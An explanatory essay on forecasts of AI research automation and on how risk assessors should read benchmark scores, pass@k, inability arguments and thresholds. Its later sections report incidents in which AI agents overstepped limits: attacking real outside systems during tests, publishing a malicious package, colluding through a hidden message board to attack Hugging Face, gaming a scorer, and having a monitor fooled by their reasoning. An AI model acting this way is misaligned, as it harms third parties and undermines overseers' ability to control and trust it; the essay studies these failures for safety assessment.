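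In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that AI is still worse than people at almost all work, but argues that progress in one narrow job, AI research, would improve AI at all the others. Cindy Wu objects that the hard part of AI research is defining a measure that a model can't game. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and that real advances show up on many of them at once.

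That reply works better for general ability than for every skill a job needs. In CoworkerBench, a general capability index was only loosely related to how well models kept confidences. An AI could improve quickly on Patel's measures and still lack a skill an employer requires.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of GATE, also expects full automation, but with a median date of 2040. In Patel's debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years at 10% to 20%. That would require AI to keep finding much more efficient ways to use roughly fixed amounts of computing and data, with each improvement making the next one easier over a very long range. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a loop. Kokotajlo, who argues the other side, considers a software-only singularity more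 likely than not. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that AI could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving rapidly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think people and organizations will determine how soon AI changes the world. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. AT&T's slow replacement of its telephone operators fits their account. The account fits less well inside an AI company, which can reorganize its own research without waiting for customers or regulators.

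### Observations that would separate these views

| Forecast | Main reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI already appears to speed up research by 1.7 times | The speed-up levels off while AI does more and more of the work |
| Patel: expert-level AI in every field by 2030 | AI research has measurable goals | Models improve on those measures but not on open-ended work |
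| Erdil: full automation around 2040 | Little evidence that software can keep improving itself | Progress keeps accelerating with a fixed amount of computing |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: institutions set the pace | Organizations change more slowly than AI does | Many firms reorganize within months of agents becoming able to do the work |
| Jones and Tonetti: gradual acceleration | Automation has been slow for 70 years | Machines take over far more than 2% of human tasks a year |

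It will take a long time to answer most of these questions from national income data. In Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, income looks the same for 75 years whether people always keep 3% of the tasks or machines eventually do them all. Income data could rule out the fastest scenario sooner, since growth near 2% in 2030 would be far below the 7.3% in the May slides.

The end of 2027 is a more useful date. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not by then. For that year, Erdil instead expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2027 at 55% and Erdil puts it at 5%. If it happened, the odds in favor of Kokotajlo's view would rise elevenfold. If it didn't, they would fall by about half, which would count against his view but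 be far from refuting it.

An AI company could run a more direct test by giving several research teams the same computing budget, letting AI choose the experiments in some teams and people in others, and comparing the resulting models. If AI chose as well as people, judgment would no longer be a bottleneck. If better AI helped none of the teams much but more computing helped all of them, the bottleneck would be hardware. The results wouldn't settle much in public unless METR or another outside evaluator saw them unredacted.

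Prices give outsiders some evidence of what limits AI research. Jones points out that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. If choosing experiments is the bottleneck, companies should bid up the pay of the few people who do it well, even as they hire fewer engineers. If computing is the bottleneck, its share of research spending should rise instead.

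## How should assessments of risk change?

Assessors of AI risk, like forecasters of automation, have to judge what a high average score implies about a long piece of work. An average over many tasks can hide rare successes and failures, and a single one can be enough to cause harm. A rare success can let someone misuse AI to cause harm deliberately, while a rare failure can lead to an accident, in which an AI system does harm that nobody asked for.

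### When somebody wants the project to succeed

Suppose a harmful project takes ten steps, all of which must succeed. If an agent does nine of them correctly 99% of the time, the outcome depends mostly on the remaining step.

| Who does the tenth step | Agent's average over the ten steps | Success in one try | At least one success in 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, which never manages it | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
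| The agent, which manages it 10% of the time | 90.1% | 9.1% | 85% |
| A person, who always manages it | 89.1% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

Suppose a project has ten steps, and an agent completes each of the first nine 99% of the time but never completes the tenth. Its average score of 89% overstates the danger it poses alone, because it can't finish the project. With a partner who can do the tenth step, it finishes 91% of the time.

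A low average can be misleading too. Suppose a person can do each of the first four steps of a five-step project 90% of the time, but the fifth only 1% of the time. Working alone, that person would complete the project 0.7% of the time. An AI system that made the first four steps certain to succeed would raise the chance of completing the project to only 1%. A system that didn't help with those four steps but raised the success rate on the fifth to 50% would raise that chance to 33%. An assessor therefore needs to know which steps likely attackers find hard, and how much the AI helps with those.

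### One success in twenty tries

If a model succeeds on 10% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Pass@k estimates this chance for k tries. It suits assessments of misuse risk because an attacker can usually discard the failures.

Pass^k suits work where every attempt has to succeed. It can understate the risk of misuse, where one success may be enough to cause harm. For example, an agent with a 10% success rate almost never succeeds 20 times in a row, so its pass^k score over 20 attempts would be close to zero.

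Retries help an attacker less if the agent always fails at the same step, or if nobody can tell which attempt worked without an expensive trial. They also help less if failures attract attention. If each try succeeds with probability p, and each failed try leads to the attacker being stopped with probability c, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

If each try has a 10% chance of succeeding, and each failed try has a 20% chance of being detected and ending the attack, the attacker's overall chance of success is at most about 36%, however many tries they plan. Detection can therefore reduce the risk even if the agent's abilities stay the same.

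### Single skills and whole chains

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on individual cybersecurity skills and on complete simulated attacks. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of AISI's practitioner-level tasks and 71.4% of its expert-level ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the same model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

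A tool that fails seven times in ten would succeed at least once in ten independent tries 97% of the time, even though a firm would hardly rely on it. That failure rate is estimated from only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be as low as about 7%. Even then, 20 independent tries would produce at least one success about three quarters of the time.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a well-defended organization. The simulated attacks begin after the attacker has gained access. AISI also notes that its test networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so c in the formula above is zero.

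Attempts can be cheap, though. In a defensive exercise, AISI found that one model uncovered a weakness involving five steps for less than £150 in usage costs, and the whole project cost under £1,000.

### Accidents under test

In 2026, AI agents entered real outside systems several times during tests. Anthropic's alignment assessment, published in September, covers four such incidents, involving seven runs. In each incident, the company had given Claude a practice exercise that required breaking into a target machine to retrieve hidden text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

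In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

Anthropic considers the configuration error the immediate cause, but it also blames the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favored continuing and for pursuing the task recklessly. To separate possible causes, it reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real changed Mythos 5's behavior little until they were unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. It acted against that target in about 69% of unaltered reruns, in 23% when it saw a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator told it that access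 was forbidden. A clear statement of what is off limits might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but not necessarily the Mythos 5 one.

The rate of such accidents depends on which runs one counts. In its first search, Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training, found no others as severe.

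Yet when Anthropic built a simulation with a similar impossible exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are compatible with the one-in-23,500 figure, because the dangerous combination of an impossible task and an apparent way around it may be rare, even though it often leads to harm when it arises. The simulated rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior.

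AISI had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The published counts imply that these were nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in their 44 runs. The pooled rate of 8% describes none of the models well. AISI attributes the behavior partly to a hard task and to instructions that sometimes made it look impossible, but some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

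### When agents share what they find

In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, only 1% to 6% of the agents used the board.

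METR traces much of the behavior to accidentally impossible tasks, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the benchmark was scored. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By those figures, an unsolved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

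Participation was also far from independent. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, METR found that over 90% joined in. If 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way into an outside system, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets in, and the average number that get in is one. If they can share discoveries, all 1,000 may follow the first, so a failure rate measured on isolated agents can't predict how many will get in.

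METR's account mostly covers one week, and the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR also relied on AI agents to analyze most of the transcripts, and the agents made errors that METR sometimes took a while to notice.

### Did earlier scores give warning?

Benchmark scores gave little warning of these incidents. An agent that honestly gives up on an impossible task scores zero, and so does an agent that attacks another company and still finds no answer. A harmful run could even have counted as a success. METR reports that agents worked out how to generate the expected answers without doing the tasks, and that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers.

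Tests aimed at bad behavior did somewhat better. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models, but says its audits before release did not lead it to expect anything this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

Anthropic also had a weak signal during training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. The version without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

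Records of earlier incidents were more informative than scores. OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May. On June 27 a monitoring tool led its staff to an ExploitGym run that was using a board for such messages, but the staff on duty advised that it didn't need to stop. OpenAI says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

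### "The model can't do the key step"

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it fails a step that any serious misuse would require. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. It applies the O-ring model to misuse, since a single missing ability should make the whole harmful project fail. The argument works only if the step meets several conditions.

| What has to be true | How it can turn out false |
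|---|---|
| Every route to the harm includes the step | Another route avoids it |
| Nobody else can supply it | A person, a specialized tool or another model does it |
| The model reached the step in the test | The model got stuck earlier, so nobody measured the step |
| The test drew out the model's full ability | A larger budget, better tools or a hint makes the model succeed |
| The model fails nearly every time | An attacker can make far more attempts than the testers did |
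| The failure lasts as long as people rely on the argument | An updated model succeeds |

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) on its single-skill tasks so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. AISI found that without the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. An inability argument based on the capped test would have understated the model's ability, because the token limit caused its failures on the sixth task. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks and expects that performance would still improve with more.

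A model may also fail a test before it reaches the step in question. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash security exercises in which it had to find a piece of information, do other work and then use the information. In many failed runs the model had never found the information, which made it seem worse at using it later than it was. With a hint about an earlier obstacle, it found the information in 95.4% of runs, compared with 65.5% when it got an uninformative message of the same length. For the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect and more of the failures came after the model had found the information, so a bottleneck identified in one model may not apply to the next.

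The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails a step in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that an attacker with 20 independent tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, testers would need about 1,170 failures in a row. Few tests of long projects run that many attempts, so an argument that the risk is low usually also needs an explanation of why the model fails.

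Even a well-supported argument can become outdated quickly. No model had completed the second of AISI's two simulated networks until a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had already reported on an earlier version of the same model, so the improvement didn't require a new product. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models improved faster than that trend. At that pace, a step four times too long for today's model would become feasible in about nine months, if length is what makes it hard.

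### Where to set a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. These thresholds are typically described in words, such as a model giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer then has to choose tests and scores as proxies for them.

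For misuse, a suitable score would estimate the chance that a realistic attacker completes the whole project, with human help and as many attempts as the attacker's resources allow. The threshold for this score should be set below the dangerous level, because models improve between tests. An average over separate steps leaves out the help and the retries, so it could wrongly place a model above or below the threshold.

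For accidents, the tolerable failure rate depends on the use. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends stricter reliability thresholds for a chatbot that handles customers' money than for an internal research assistant. It cites the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which sets target failure rates according to how bad the consequences would be. The reliability threshold should also be higher when no person reviews an agent's actions before they take effect.

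Suppose a company runs an agent ten million times a year and will tolerate one severe accident a year. The allowed rate is one in ten million runs, which is far too low to confirm by testing the agent alone. An agent that attempts something severe once in 1,000 runs could still meet that target if a monitor misses 1% of attempts and containment fails for 1% of those, though this assumes that the safeguards fail independently.

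The Mythos 5 incident is a reason to doubt that assumption. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Like Challenger's second O-ring, the backup was vulnerable to the same cause as the part it backed up. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can stop a run as it happens, reliably caught the behavior in Anthropic's tests.

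### The cost of false alarms

A developer who judges every model by its worst result will sometimes delay a useful system unnecessarily, because the worst result depends heavily on the scenario. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs of Anthropic's impossible exercise and tried to leave its restricted environment in 59% of runs of another test, but it never attacked the target in a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. The ranking of models also changes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its environment, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

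Test conditions can also exaggerate the risk to ordinary users. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in its products. But these incidents happened when companies ran models internally without those protections. Newer models aren't always safer, either. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

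False alarms are numerous when real problems are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a dangerous flaw, and a strict test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 20% of the safe ones. Then 81% of the flagged models are safe. Delaying every flagged model is still worthwhile if a dangerous release would do more than about five times as much harm as a delay, assuming the delay allows the developer to fix the flaw. Releasing a model that might attack hospitals' computers could easily do that much harm, though releasing one that might draft poor marketing copy probably wouldn't.

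A second, more careful check can remove false alarms. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, more than a million for every run that turned out to belong to an incident. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Similarly, a developer who gets a bad worst-case result can run more trials of that scenario and find out how often users would encounter it before deciding whether to delay the release.

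The small drop in Mythos 5's alignment scores shows why this is difficult in practice. A rule against releasing any model with a drop that small would have blocked many models whose scores fell only because of noise. But repeating the same tests might not have revealed the problem, because none of the tests included an exercise with no permitted solution.
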